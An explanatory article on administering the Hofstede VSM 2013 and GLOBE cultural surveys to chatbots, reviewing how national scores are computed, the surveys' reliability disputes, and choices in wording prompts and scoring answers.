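# Giving the Hofstede and GLOBE Cultural Surveys to a Chatbot: Method, Scoring and What the Answers Show About Bias

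## The two surveys and how people's answers become national scores

The Hofstede and GLOBE surveys are questionnaires for comparing national cultures. Researchers ask groups of people in many countries the same questions, average the answers for each country, and convert the averages into scores on a few scales called cultural dimensions. One scale, power distance, runs from societies where people expect a say in decisions to societies where they accept orders from above. A country's scores on all of a survey's dimensions make up its national profile. Since 2023, researchers have also given these questionnaires to chatbots built on language models and compared the answers with the national profiles to find the closest match.

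In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the 24 content questions from Hofstede's 2013 Values Survey Module (VSM 2013). Each chatbot answered the questions 50 times with no nationality named and 50 times for each of six countries when instructed to adopt that country's culture, for a total of 8,400 answers per chatbot. The researchers averaged each batch of 50 as if 50 people had filled in the form, computed six dimension scores, and measured how far these were from the published scores of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. With no nationality named, five of the eight chatbots scored closest to the United States.

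Reading that result as an American bias assumes that the scores mean roughly the same thing for a chatbot as for a country. Knowing how the scores are produced helps in judging that assumption.

### Hofstede's six dimensions

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist, joined IBM in 1965 to manage its personnel research. Between 1967 and 1973 the company surveyed its employees in 72 countries about matters such as pay, job security and relations with superiors. In *What did GLOBE really measure?*, Hofstede (2006) explains that the surveys were designed as a management tool, not to study culture, and grew out of open-ended interviews with staff in nine countries. He used the stored answers to compare nations years later.

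The files held more than 100,000 completed questionnaires. In *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, Hofstede (2011) recalls struggling for a long time to analyze them person by person before finding that they made much more sense when he compared countries' mean answers. Secretaries and engineers answered differently, but the countries came out in the same order for both groups. He then looked for questions whose country averages rose and fell together, and each group of such questions became a dimension.

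Hofstede's 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* introduced four dimensions and covered 40 countries. He had already found the same main country differences outside IBM, when he gave some of the IBM questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who worked for other organizations and were attending a business school in Lausanne (Hofstede, 2002, *Dimensions do not exist*). A fifth dimension came from Michael Harris Bond's research team, which surveyed 23 countries with a questionnaire first written in Chinese. The sixth came from Michael Minkov's analysis of the World Values Survey, a long-running opinion poll of adult populations.

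The VSM is the set of questions that Hofstede released so that others could repeat and extend his comparisons. He had misgivings about releasing it, and in a 2013 article he called the comparison of national cultures complex anthropological research, "not something for amateurs". Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 30 questions. Six cover the respondent's sex, age, schooling, job, current nationality and nationality at birth. The other 24 are used to calculate the scores, with four questions for each dimension and five possible answers to each question.

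| Dimension | What it concerns | Two of its four questions | Answers that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | How far people with little power expect and accept that others have more | How important is it that your boss consults you about your work? How often are subordinates afraid to contradict the boss? | Consultation matters little; subordinates are often afraid |
| Individualism (against collectivism) | Whether people look after themselves and their close family, or belong for life to a group that protects them in return for loyalty | How important is time for your personal or home life? How important is a job that family and friends respect? | Personal time matters a lot; the respect of family and friends matters little |
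| Masculinity (against femininity) | Whether men should be tough and women tender, or both should be modest and tender | How important is recognition for good performance? How important are pleasant people to work with? | Recognition matters a lot; pleasant colleagues matter little |
| Uncertainty avoidance | How threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations | How often do you feel nervous or tense? Is it wrong to break a company rule even when that would help the company? | Often nervous; yes, it is wrong |
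| Long-term orientation | Whether people direct their efforts to the future, or to the present and past | How important is thrift? How proud are you to be a citizen of your country? | Thrift matters a lot; little pride |
| Indulgence (against restraint) | How freely people gratify the desire to enjoy life | How important is keeping time free for fun? Are you a happy person? | Free time matters a lot; usually or always happy |

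Some of the labels are hard to guess from the questions alone. None of the masculinity questions mentions men or women. Hofstede chose that name because it was the only dimension on which men consistently scored higher than women. National pride counts against long-term orientation only because countries that are higher on one tend to be lower on the other.

The published scores run from roughly 0 to 100 and exist for 76 to 93 countries, depending on the dimension. They seldom change, but the American individualism score has dropped markedly. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes the scores, attributes the drop to a newer study of 56 countries in its *Frequently asked questions*. A finding that a chatbot is "close to the United States" therefore depends a little on which edition of the scores the researchers used.

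### GLOBE's nine dimensions, each measured twice

GLOBE stands for Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness, a research program that the management scholar Robert House founded in 1991. About 170 collaborators gathered its data between 1994 and 1997. GLOBE Project's *About the Study* reports a sample of 17,300 middle managers from 951 organizations in 62 societies. The organizations were all in food processing, financial services or telecommunications. The project counts societies rather than countries because a few countries supplied two samples. East and West Germany have separate entries, as do Black and white South Africans.

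House modeled GLOBE on Hofstede's work and started from the five dimensions Hofstede used at the time. According to Hofstede, the GLOBE team kept the labels power distance and uncertainty avoidance, but not necessarily their meanings. The team split collectivism in two, divided masculinity into assertiveness and gender egalitarianism, changed long-term orientation to future orientation, and added humane orientation and performance orientation. The definitions below condense those in the GLOBE Project's *GLOBE Culture Dimensions, Definitions, and Scale Items*, and each comes with one question.

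| Dimension | What it concerns | One question, from answer 1 to answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | Encouragement and reward for improvement and excellence | Innovation brings substantial rewards … no rewards |
| Assertiveness | How confrontational and aggressive people are with one another | People are generally tough … tender |
| Future orientation | Planning, investing and putting off rewards | The norm is to plan for the future … to accept the status quo |
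| Humane orientation | Encouragement and reward for fairness, generosity and kindness | People are very concerned about others … not at all |
| Institutional collectivism | How far institutions reward sharing and acting together | The economic system serves individual interests … collective interests |
| In-group collectivism | Pride, loyalty and cohesion in families and organizations | Aging parents generally live with their children: strongly agree … strongly disagree |
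| Gender egalitarianism | How far a society minimizes inequality between the sexes | Men are more likely to hold high office … women are |
| Power distance | Acceptance of authority, power differences and status privileges | Power sits at the top … the whole society shares it |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Reliance on norms, rules and procedures to make the future predictable | Rules or laws cover almost all situations … very few |

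The managers answered these questions in a form that takes about an hour. Half of them received a version about their own organization, so the societal answers come from the other half. The societal version, GLOBE Project's *Form Beta* (2006), opens with 39 questions about how the respondent's society is, with instructions to leave aside how it should be. GLOBE uses these answers to measure what it calls practices. A later part, after a list of leadership traits, asks largely the same questions with "should be" in place of "is", to measure what GLOBE calls values. In the first part, for example, managers rate their society on a scale that runs from followers having to obey leaders without question to followers challenging leaders they disagree with. In the later part, they mark where on that scale their society should be.

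Each society thus has 18 scores, nine for practices and nine for values. Hofstede, citing GLOBE's figures, reports that on seven of the nine dimensions, societies with high practice scores tended to have low value scores. The correlation was −0.62 for uncertainty avoidance, −0.61 for institutional collectivism and −0.43 for power distance. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites, and 0 that they are unrelated.) Gender egalitarianism was the only dimension with a statistically significant positive correlation, at 0.32. Researchers dispute why managers answered this way, as part of a larger dispute over what GLOBE measures.

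A chatbot that scores high on uncertainty avoidance will resemble one group of societies when compared with the practice scores, but will tend to resemble a different group, quite possibly the first group's opposites, when compared with the value scores. A study that reports a "GLOBE profile" without saying which set of scores it used omits a choice that can reverse the finding.

The two surveys also differ in what respondents report on. Most VSM questions are about the respondents themselves, such as what they want from a job, how nervous they feel and how good their health is. GLOBE's practice questions are about what managers observe around them. A chatbot has no health to report, but it can describe a society because it has learned from a great deal of writing about societies. However, many GLOBE questions begin "In this society", which refers to nothing unless the researcher names a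 society.

*The New GLOBE Project Integrative Model of Outstanding Leadership* (2026) reports a much larger GLOBE study, with 44,971 respondents in 134 societies. Its subject is leadership, so it does not replace the older scores on the nine dimensions.

### Scores that describe a society

A dimension score on either survey starts from group averages. In the VSM, the researcher takes differences between the average answers to certain questions, weights them, and adds a constant. The same arithmetic would work on one person's answers, and people ask Hofstede's organization whether they can compute their own scores. *Research and VSM*, its page for users, says, "You can, but they do not reveal your culture." One person's answers reflect both their society and their own character, and the scores can't separate the two.

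Even with more data from the same person, a dimension such as long-term orientation might not describe anything about an individual. The questions in a dimension are grouped together because of a pattern among countries, and that pattern may vanish among people within any one country. For example, countries that value thrift more on average tend to have less national pride, but thrifty people aren't necessarily less patriotic than their neighbors, and in some countries they may well be more patriotic.

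GLOBE's scales have the same restriction. The GLOBE Project's *Guidelines for the Use of GLOBE Culture and Leadership Scales* (2006) warn that the project built the scales to explain differences between societies or organizations, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to work equally well on differences between individuals. A survey of a single country leaves out the differences that the societal scales measure. The page for VSM users also rules out single-country studies. The proper use is to compare matched samples, which are groups of people alike in everything relevant except nationality.

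A chatbot is neither a person nor a society, so researchers have to decide how to treat it. Luther and Brown treated each pairing of a chatbot with a nationality instruction as a separate population, and ran the questionnaire 50 times because Hofstede recommends 50 respondents. Averaging over 50 people cancels much of what is personal to each and leaves what they have in common. Fifty runs of one chatbot differ only through chance in how the program picks its words, so averaging them removes that chance variation and leaves the tendency of one program under one wording of the questions. That tendency is worth measuring, but even when its six scores match a country's, the process that produced them is quite different.

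### What a chatbot does with a survey question

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece based on the text so far, and the program draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats. If a researcher has told the chatbot to reply with a single digit from 1 to 5, one draw may determine the whole survey answer. Many recent chatbots write out reasoning first, so the digit also depends on the draws that produced that reasoning.

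A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. The model gives each candidate $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A value near zero makes the program pick the likeliest candidate almost every time, while a high value evens out the chances. Suppose that at temperature 1 a chatbot's chances of answering 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to some VSM question are 20, 60, 15, 4 and 1 percent. Over many runs its average answer is 2.06. At temperature 2 the chance of a 2 drops to about 41 percent, the chance of a 5 rises to about 5 percent, and the average becomes 2.34. Near temperature zero the average is simply 2.

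Luther and Brown set the temperature to its maximum so that the answers would vary as they do in a human population. The answers do vary, but because of the temperature setting rather than differences between people. As the example shows, this setting can also shift the average answers used to calculate the dimension scores. On a question with a weight of 35, a shift of 0.28 alone changes the dimension score by nearly ten points.

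The text before the question can also affect the answer. Developers and researchers can put system instructions before the conversation to tell the chatbot how to behave throughout. A nationality instruction, which research papers often call cultural prompting, usually goes there. It changes the text from which the model calculates its probabilities but not the model itself, and a different wording of the same instruction may change those probabilities differently.

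The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it in English. That writing includes people's opinions about their jobs and families, as well as management textbooks that explain Hofstede's dimensions and list the country scores. When a chatbot plays a Japanese employee, its answer might reflect how Japanese employees write or how a textbook describes them, and you can't tell which from the digit alone.

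In the second stage, people, or other models following written guidelines, judge the model's replies, and the developer trains it to give more replies like the ones they prefer. The aim is usually a helpful, courteous and inoffensive assistant. This training could easily affect the model's answers to a values survey. A model that has learned to sound considerate may rate pleasant colleagues "very important", which lowers its masculinity score and moves it toward the countries Hofstede calls feminine, even though no country's culture caused the shift.

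The same stage teaches models to decline some requests. A chatbot may respond to the question about national pride by explaining that it has no nationality, which is true but can't be scored. Luther and Brown altered every question slightly so that all their chatbots would answer. They also dropped Google's Gemini models, which often failed to follow instructions or gave unrelated replies in early tests. Others have had less trouble. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces a set of VSM answers from the older GPT-3.5 that contains only numbers. Such answers are easy to score, but a number alone doesn't show whether opinions, textbooks or training in politeness produced it.

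### Three senses of "cultural bias"

Papers on this subject use "cultural bias" loosely. It can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Cultural bias most commonly means that a chatbot's default profile, the scores it gets when nobody names a nationality, is closer to some countries' scores than to others'. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) used ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart to place OpenAI's GPT models on the same two-dimensional map as 112 countries and territories. It defined bias as the straight-line distance between a model's point and a country's. Luther and Brown instead add up the gaps on the six Hofstede dimensions. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 points from the United States, an average of under nine points per dimension, and GPT-5 was 87 points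 away. Yet the defaults of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were nearest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries.

Some country will always be the closest match to a chatbot's answers, even if the match is poor. *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT* (2024) compared ChatGPT's pattern of answers on the nine GLOBE dimensions with those of 60 countries and regions and found it distinct from all of them. When a study compares only six countries, as Luther and Brown's does, "closest to the United States" is a fairly modest claim.

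"Cultural bias" can also mean that a chatbot portrays some countries inaccurately when told to speak for them. When Luther and Brown told the chatbots to adopt French culture, all eight scored closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average. Japan's published masculinity score is very high, but the chatbots scored low on masculinity whether or not the instruction named Japan. None of the eight scored very close to China, including the two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

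A chatbot's default answers can be lopsided even if it portrays other nationalities well, and it can portray them poorly even if its default isn't lopsided. Llama 3.1's default answers were fairly close to those of Iran, India and France, so they hardly look American. But when it was told to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers moved further from that country's in five cases out of six. Another chatbot might have an American default but imitate a Japanese manager very well on request. Whether its default matters would then depend on how often users, or the companies that build products on it, think to specify a nationality.

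The remaining sense of bias is unequal treatment of users, where people from some countries get worse advice, more refusals or more mistaken assumptions than people from others. This is probably what most people fear when they hear that a chatbot is biased. It may follow from a lopsided default, as when someone in Jakarta asks how to disagree with a supervisor and gets advice suited to an office in Chicago. It may also have other causes, such as a model writing worse Indonesian than English. To detect it, a researcher would keep the request the same, vary who appears to be asking, and judge the replies. Neither the VSM nor GLOBE can do this, because the chatbot is filling in a survey rather than responding to a user.

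## How well the surveys measure national culture in people

The chatbot's answers will be compared with human scores, so the choice of survey depends partly on how good those scores are. A survey is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its makers say it measures.

### The VSM 2013 in 57 countries

Most of the published Hofstede scores, those for the four original dimensions, come from the IBM surveys and later additions rather than from the VSM 2013. Hofstede has since replaced many of the questions, so the new questionnaire needed its own test. Only one of the four current power distance questions, for example, resembles an original.

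For *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) asked 22,863 people in 57 countries the 12 questions for individualism, power distance and indulgence, as part of a bigger survey on social norms. About four in five respondents were students, and the average age was 25.

They first checked whether the four questions in each scale belong together, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ questions put on a common scale,

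$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between pairs of questions. Each data point here is a country's average answer, and the researchers first reverse any question that counts against the dimension. If all four questions put the countries in the same order with the same gaps, alpha is 1. If the questions have nothing to do with one another, it is about 0. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, which for four questions takes an average correlation of about 0.37.

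| Scale | Alpha, everyone | Alpha, female students aged 18 to 28 | Correlation with the published country scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

By the formula, the alphas in the first column correspond to average correlations of about 0.01, −0.12 and 0.10. Gerlach and Eriksson followed the coding in Hofstede's manual, so the negative alpha for power distance is unlikely to come from forgetting to reverse a question, which is a common cause. It means that countries scoring high on one power distance question tended to score slightly low on the others. The four answers therefore partly cancel when added up, and two countries can get the same total from opposite answers.

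The validity correlations in the last column mean that the new scores account for only 3 to 8 percent of the variation in the published ones. Gerlach and Eriksson had set 0.60 as adequate and anything under 0.40 as inadequate. The best single question, and the one resembling an original, asked whether an organization should avoid giving people two bosses. It correlated at 0.54 with published power distance. The question about time for personal life correlated at −0.20 with published individualism, so if anything the relationship was the opposite of the one expected.

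One possible problem is that the samples were young city students, many of whom have never had a boss. Gerlach and Eriksson checked whether the students were unusual by comparing their answers about personal autonomy with those of nationally representative samples from the World Values Survey. Across 46 countries the two sets correlated at 0.65, so the students did reflect national differences on that subject. They could still be unrepresentative on questions about work, but this result makes it more likely that the problem is the questionnaire.

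Real people who fill in the same form may not score close to their own country either. When Luther and Brown's chatbots failed to match France's scores, the questionnaire may have caused some of the error. A fairer comparison would use French people's answers to the same questions, and Gerlach and Eriksson's public data would allow this for half of the 24.

### Hofstede's reply, and the case for the published scores

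The complaint predates the VSM 2013. In 2001 Spector, Cooper and Sparks reported poor and sometimes negative alphas for the 1994 version in 23 countries. Hofstede replied that the scales must be reliable because the validity of the country scores was well established. He also suggested that the team had matched its samples poorly. Spector and Cooper then adjusted for the respondents' demographics and found no improvement.

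Hofstede's inference is sound, because a measure that is mostly noise can't agree with much else. But he was relying largely on the validity of scores from older questions. The 2021 test checked the new questions directly and found little agreement. Hofstede has a stronger argument against critics who compute alpha across individuals. He points out that his original power distance questions correlated across country averages but not at all among individual IBM employees. This doesn't answer Gerlach and Eriksson's criticism of the VSM 2013, because they also used country averages.

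Hofstede reported alphas of 0.84 for his original power distance scale and 0.77 for individualism. But he had picked those questions because their answers moved together across countries, so a high alpha in the same data isn't very surprising.

The published scores have better support than the questionnaire. In 2012 Taras, Steel and Kirkman pooled replications in a meta-analysis and found country differences fairly close to Hofstede's, although the match had weakened over time. Many of those replications used other questionnaires. A reviewer of Gerlach and Eriksson's paper raised the possibility of publication bias, since studies that fail to reproduce famous scores may go unpublished and so be left out of a meta-analysis. The suspicion is reasonable. Taras's team tried to include unpublished work, but neither they nor anyone else has measured how much bias remained.

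Comparisons between large independent surveys are less exposed to this problem. *Individualism–collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, 2026) re-examined Hofstede's individualism scores. Across the 37 countries in its *Online Supplementary Materials*, Hofstede's scores correlated at 0.70 to 0.79 with four other measures, including GLOBE's, while those four correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.92. So Hofstede's scores contain real information but are less consistent with the other measures. According to Akaliyski and colleagues, they overstate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. This error matters because researchers often test whether a chatbot is more American than Chinese or Japanese.

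### Why GLOBE's practices and values point in opposite directions

GLOBE's published scores come from its own questions, so giving those questions to a chatbot avoids the mismatch that affects the VSM. GLOBE's main puzzle is that practices and values correlate negatively on seven of its nine dimensions. Researchers had expected a positive correlation, on the theory that people who value equality tend to build more equal societies.

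The GLOBE team suggested that societies want more of what they lack. Maseland and van Hoorn (2009) turned this into an economic argument in *Explaining the Negative Correlation between Values and Practices*. If a government destroyed its citizens' bread, they would say leaders should provide more, and if it flooded the country with bread, the same people would call for less. They would like bread as much as before, but the worth of one more loaf would change. Maseland and van Hoorn conclude that "should be" questions mostly measure whether people want a bit more or less than they have now, which economists call a marginal preference. They think Hofstede's survey has the same weakness. They propose instead asking people to imagine that their society no longer exists and to choose a new one from four combinations of freedom and equality.

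Hofstede has a different explanation. He doubts that a manager in a local food company can compare the whole society with others, and thinks such a manager describes it by criticizing how it falls short of an ideal. Maseland and van Hoorn object that this explains why the two sets of answers differ, but not why societies with the highest practice scores should have the lowest value scores.

In *Negative practice–value correlations in the GLOBE data*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2010) review the argument and report Brewer and Venaik's objection that hardly any GLOBE questions contain words such as "more" or "less". They answer that the words are implied, since someone who says people should be tough probably means tougher than now. But they also offer several rival explanations. Managers answered the "is" questions first, which may have set a reference point for the "should be" questions. A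 discontented minority may also have chosen the ends of the scale, pulling the two averages in opposite directions.

The correlation can also mislead. Suppose five countries score 9 on a practice and 8 on the matching value, and five others score 8 and 9. The correlation is −1, even though all ten countries score high on both. GLOBE's value scores do cluster on some dimensions. For example, every society's value score for power distance is low. Taras and colleagues consider the puzzle unresolved.

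If the bread argument is right, a society's value scores partly reflect what its managers felt they lacked. A chatbot doesn't experience a shortage of rules or equality, so a match with those scores wouldn't show that it shares the society's values. If question order is responsible, asking the chatbot each question in a fresh conversation removes the effect from its answers but not from the managers' answers.

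### What Hofstede and the GLOBE team disagreed about

The puzzle was part of a wider dispute between Hofstede and the GLOBE researchers in the *Journal of International Business Studies* in 2006. Hofstede distinguishes the desired, what people want for themselves, from the desirable, what they think people ought to want. For example, in countries where IBM employees preferred a more directive boss for themselves, more of them also agreed that employees in general should have a greater say in decisions. He argues that his questions mostly measured the desired and that GLOBE's "should be" questions measured the desirable.

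The two surveys can therefore give different results for dimensions with the same name. Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores correlated at −0.62 with GLOBE's practice scores for uncertainty avoidance and at 0.35 with its value scores. For power distance, the correlations were 0.57 with practice scores and about zero with value scores.

Hofstede also reanalyzed GLOBE's 18 scores for 56 countries and found that five underlying factors accounted for about 76 percent of the variation. The largest factor correlated positively with national wealth (0.75) and negatively with his power distance scores. Other factors correlated with his scores for individualism, uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation. He concluded that the managers' answers fit his model, whatever the GLOBE researchers had intended. The GLOBE team called the reanalysis inappropriate and its results incomprehensible, and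 denied that its own questions were too abstract.

Part of his reanalysis supports GLOBE, although he is its best-known critic. Working from the 78 individual questions, he found that 12 of the 18 dimension scores were distinct and reliable country measures. The other six included both power distance scores. This is still a better record than the VSM 2013 has so far.

### Old answers, revised scores

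IBM employees answered the Hofstede survey more than fifty years ago, and managers answered the GLOBE survey about thirty years ago, while a chatbot's training text includes much recent writing. A chatbot that describes today's South Korea accurately may therefore give answers far from scores based on South Koreans of two generations ago.

Some evidence suggests that national differences have narrowed but not disappeared. In *Re-Examining The Validity of Hofstede's Power Distance Dimension* (2026), Yi surveyed 1,238 employees in Mexico, France, Great Britain and New Zealand. Differences in power distance persisted but looked smaller than Hofstede's rankings imply. However, Yi used a new questionnaire, which may account for some of the narrowing.

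Komisarof and Akaliyski (2025) explain in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* that The Culture Factor replaced all its individualism scores, including the American one, in October 2023. The new scores draw partly on the World Values Survey and place East Asian societies near the middle of the scale or even close to the United States. Hofstede's own website kept the old scores. It also differs from The Culture Factor's site on long-term orientation, but the two sites agree on the other four dimensions.

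GLOBE is running a new wave of its survey, called GLOBE 2020. The GLOBE Project's handbook for the study describes a plan to repeat the original questions with at least 300 managers per country and measure how cultures have changed. According to the project's press kit, the study has more than 70,000 respondents and adds trust and religiosity as dimensions. But the handbook says collaborators will get the full set of country data only after four main papers. For now, chatbot researchers are working with culture scores from the 1990s.

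### Is a country a culture?

A more basic objection is that countries don't have single cultures to measure. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* and found that about 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. By Hofstede's own figure, country accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variation in IBM employees' answers. Borders often don't match older communities, as in Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Taras and colleagues think it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes.

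Defenders reply that schools, laws and media still largely follow national borders, and Hofstede insisted that his model describes only nations. Country averages can also differ reliably even when individuals' answers overlap a lot. If country accounts for 20 percent of the variation in answers and a researcher samples 50 people per country, about 93 percent of the variation among the averages reflects real differences between countries, and the rest comes from who happened to take part. If country accounts for only 4.2 percent, the figure is about 69 percent with 50 people per country and about 95 percent with 400.

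This answer justifies comparing averages, but it doesn't show that the average describes a typical French person. A chatbot told to respond as "a French person" has no single correct answer to give, because French people differ from one another far more than France differs from its neighbors.

### Which survey suits a chatbot

In *When elephants fight, the grass gets trampled*, a comment on the dispute, Smith (2006) argued that averaging people's reports about themselves and averaging their views of their society are different procedures. Each has its own errors, and neither is the best way to describe a national culture. With a chatbot, the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

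For a default profile, the VSM is easier to use than the GLOBE survey because it is much shorter and most of its questions make sense with no country named. A researcher can also compare the results with Luther and Brown's. But Gerlach and Eriksson advise using other instruments even with people. Researchers who still use the VSM would do well to publish the answer to each question, because each dimension score combines answers that may not measure the same thing.

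GLOBE's practice questions are a better fit for testing how a chatbot portrays a named society, because they ask only for a description and the published scores come from the same questions. Researchers should probably give less weight to power distance. If the chatbot's answers differ from those managers gave in the 1990s, the reason may be only that the society has changed. The value questions are harder to recommend until someone establishes what the managers' answers to them meant.

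## Wording the questions and recording the chatbot's answers

Hofstede and the GLOBE team wrote their questions for people who have jobs, bosses and countries, so a researcher who gives the questions to a chatbot must decide what to change. Every change makes the comparison with the published human scores less direct.

### Who the question is about

Question 19 of the VSM is "How proud are you to be a citizen of your country?" A chatbot isn't a citizen of any country, so it may refuse to answer or add a disclaimer. To get an answer from every chatbot, Luther and Brown instead used "How proud is the average person to be a citizen of their country?" This changes what the answer means, because the question is now about the average person rather than the respondent.

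| Wording | What the chatbot's answer measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "How proud are you to be a citizen of your country?" | How the chatbot replies when addressed as a citizen | It may refuse, or make up a nationality |
| The same question, after an instruction to play an average person | How the chatbot plays a character | The researcher chose the character |
| "How proud is the average person to be a citizen of their country?" | An estimate of other people's pride | It may differ from what the chatbot favors, and no country is named |
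| Should people be proud of their country? (a new question) | Whether the chatbot favors national pride | No country has published scores for it |

When a question asks about the average person, the researcher compares the chatbot's estimate of others with people's reports about themselves. These can differ, since someone can think that most people are proud of their country without being proud of it themselves.

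Luther and Brown changed only part of the form, rewording nine questions about private life, feelings, health and national pride to be about the average person. The questions about an ideal job still mention "your boss" and "your family and friends", and the last four questions on the form still ask whether "you agree" with a statement. The indulgence score therefore consists only of estimates about the average person. The uncertainty avoidance score combines estimates of that person's health and nervousness with the chatbot's own agreement with two statements about management.

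Even in the default condition, which named no nationality, Luther and Brown gave the system instruction "You are an average person answering a survey question." Their default profiles therefore show chatbots playing an average person, and might look different without that role. For Japan, the chatbot played an average person from Japan and had to say how proud "the average person" is, which could mean people in Japan or people in general.

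GLOBE's practice questions avoid "you", but the prompt still has to name a society. Messner, Greene and Matalone (2023), in *From Bytes to Biases*, gave the 39 practice questions to ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Google's Bard with the phrase "in society", which could mean any society. A chatbot might average over all the societies in its training text or describe the one that the text covers most. The paper calls the result "cultural self-perception", but none of the questions is about the chatbot. If the chatbot's answers match Australia's practice scores, it has described an unnamed society much as Australian managers described their own.

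A sensible procedure is to ask the original question first, without assigning the chatbot a role, count the refusals, and then run an altered wording as a separate test. Rewording from the start hides how often the original would have failed, and it may not solve the problem. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*) reworded a question about God to get around one model's refusals, but this only moved the unreliability to another question.

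### Nerves, health and bosses

Six of the VSM's 24 questions are about the respondent's own life and don't apply to a chatbot. They ask how nervous and how happy respondents are, whether other people or circumstances stop them from doing what they want, how healthy they are, how proud they are of their country, and how often they have known subordinates to be afraid of contradicting a boss. The questions about an ideal job are less of a problem because Geert Hofstede BV's form tells people to disregard their present job, "if you have one", so these questions are hypothetical for everyone.

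One solution is to omit the awkward questions. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, dropped World Values Survey questions about income, health and personal experience, changed "your life" to "human life" in others, and still had 143 questions. The VSM has only four questions per dimension, which is too few to drop any. Without the six awkward questions, uncertainty avoidance and indulgence would each lose their two most heavily weighted questions, and power distance and long-term orientation would lose one each.

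The individualism and masculinity scores don't use any of the six questions. A researcher could treat those two scores as the main result and report the other four separately, with a warning. Messner and colleagues chose GLOBE partly to avoid this problem. Hofstede's measure of uncertainty avoidance is largely about stress, which they hope a language model can't experience, while GLOBE's is about rules.

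### Writing new questions instead

In *What Culture is ChatGPT's AI?*, Rauhala and Xin (2024) proposed testing ChatGPT on dimensions from both surveys. They plan to select multiple-choice questions from the 199 scale questions in the original surveys, although their abstract's phrase "formulating a set of questions" sounds like writing new ones. They would favor questions that separate countries sharply and bear on a practical use such as military planning, then judge whether ChatGPT could sensibly answer each one in its original phrasing. The paper reports no answers from ChatGPT.

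ChatGPT would also be told to answer as a human being "maximally representative of its own processing characteristics". Unlike the average-person role, this role is meant to bring out the chatbot's own tendencies. But it is hard to say what such a human would be like, and ChatGPT might play a stereotype of a computer-like person.

Entirely new questions could suit a chatbot better. For example, a researcher might ask what an employee should do when the boss is wrong, which a chatbot can answer without playing a role or pretending to have experience. New questions also wouldn't be in the management textbooks it was trained on. However, no country has scores on them, so the researcher would first have to survey people in many countries.

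Using only some of the original questions creates a smaller version of this problem, because each published score combines several questions. The researcher would need country averages for individual questions, which Gerlach and Eriksson's data provide for 12 of the VSM's 24. For *AI Meets Culture*, the consultancy The Culture Factor had ChatGPT answer the firm's 42-question Culture Compass. It compares one person's preferences with national norms, so it treats the chatbot as an individual rather than a population.

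### A number, reasons or probabilities

Luther and Brown told the chatbots to reply with a number and no reasons, which makes the answers easy to score but hard to interpret. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes a stricter method, in which the chatbot can only fill in a template with one of the listed answers. This prevents unusable replies but also refusals, so the researcher can't tell when the chatbot would have declined to answer.

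Researchers can also ask the chatbot for its reasons before it gives a number. The reasons may show that it is describing Americans or reciting Hofstede, although they don't necessarily reflect what produced the number. Asking for them can also change the answer. In Libovický's tests with randomly drawn answers, asking for reasons first brought Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen closer to American survey data but moved EuroLLM further away.

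Libovický recommends asking the chatbot for reasons, partly on the good argument that people who use chatbots usually get replies longer than a single digit. A closer match with human answers is not a good reason to prefer a format, because the researcher is trying to measure that match.

*QSTN* (2025), a framework for giving questionnaires to language models, can read the probability of each answer directly from the model, or let the model write freely and classify the reply afterwards. Direct probabilities remove the need for repeated runs when the reply is a single digit, but not every provider makes them available. Free replies are closer to ordinary use, but the person or model classifying them can make mistakes.

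A researcher can also ask the chatbot to give a probability for each answer. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) used this method to study how four models represent national populations. The method works well for a named country, but for a default profile it has the same drawback as the average-person wording, because a spread of answers describes a group of people rather than the chatbot.

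### The midpoint and the order of the answers

The VSM labels all five answers to every question. The middle answer is "undecided" for the statements at the end and "sometimes", "fair" or "of moderate importance" elsewhere. Messner and colleagues tried explaining the middle answer on GLOBE's seven-point scale, but the chatbots then chose it very often, so they removed the explanation. Even then, the middle answer, 4, was Bard's most common answer on 30 of the 39 questions and ChatGPT's on 11.

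A chatbot that answers 4, the midpoint, to many questions in a row may be describing society as moderate or avoiding a commitment, and the scores would be the same either way. Removing the midpoint would force a choice, but the people who took the original survey could choose it. It is better to keep the labels they saw and report how often the chatbot chose the midpoint.

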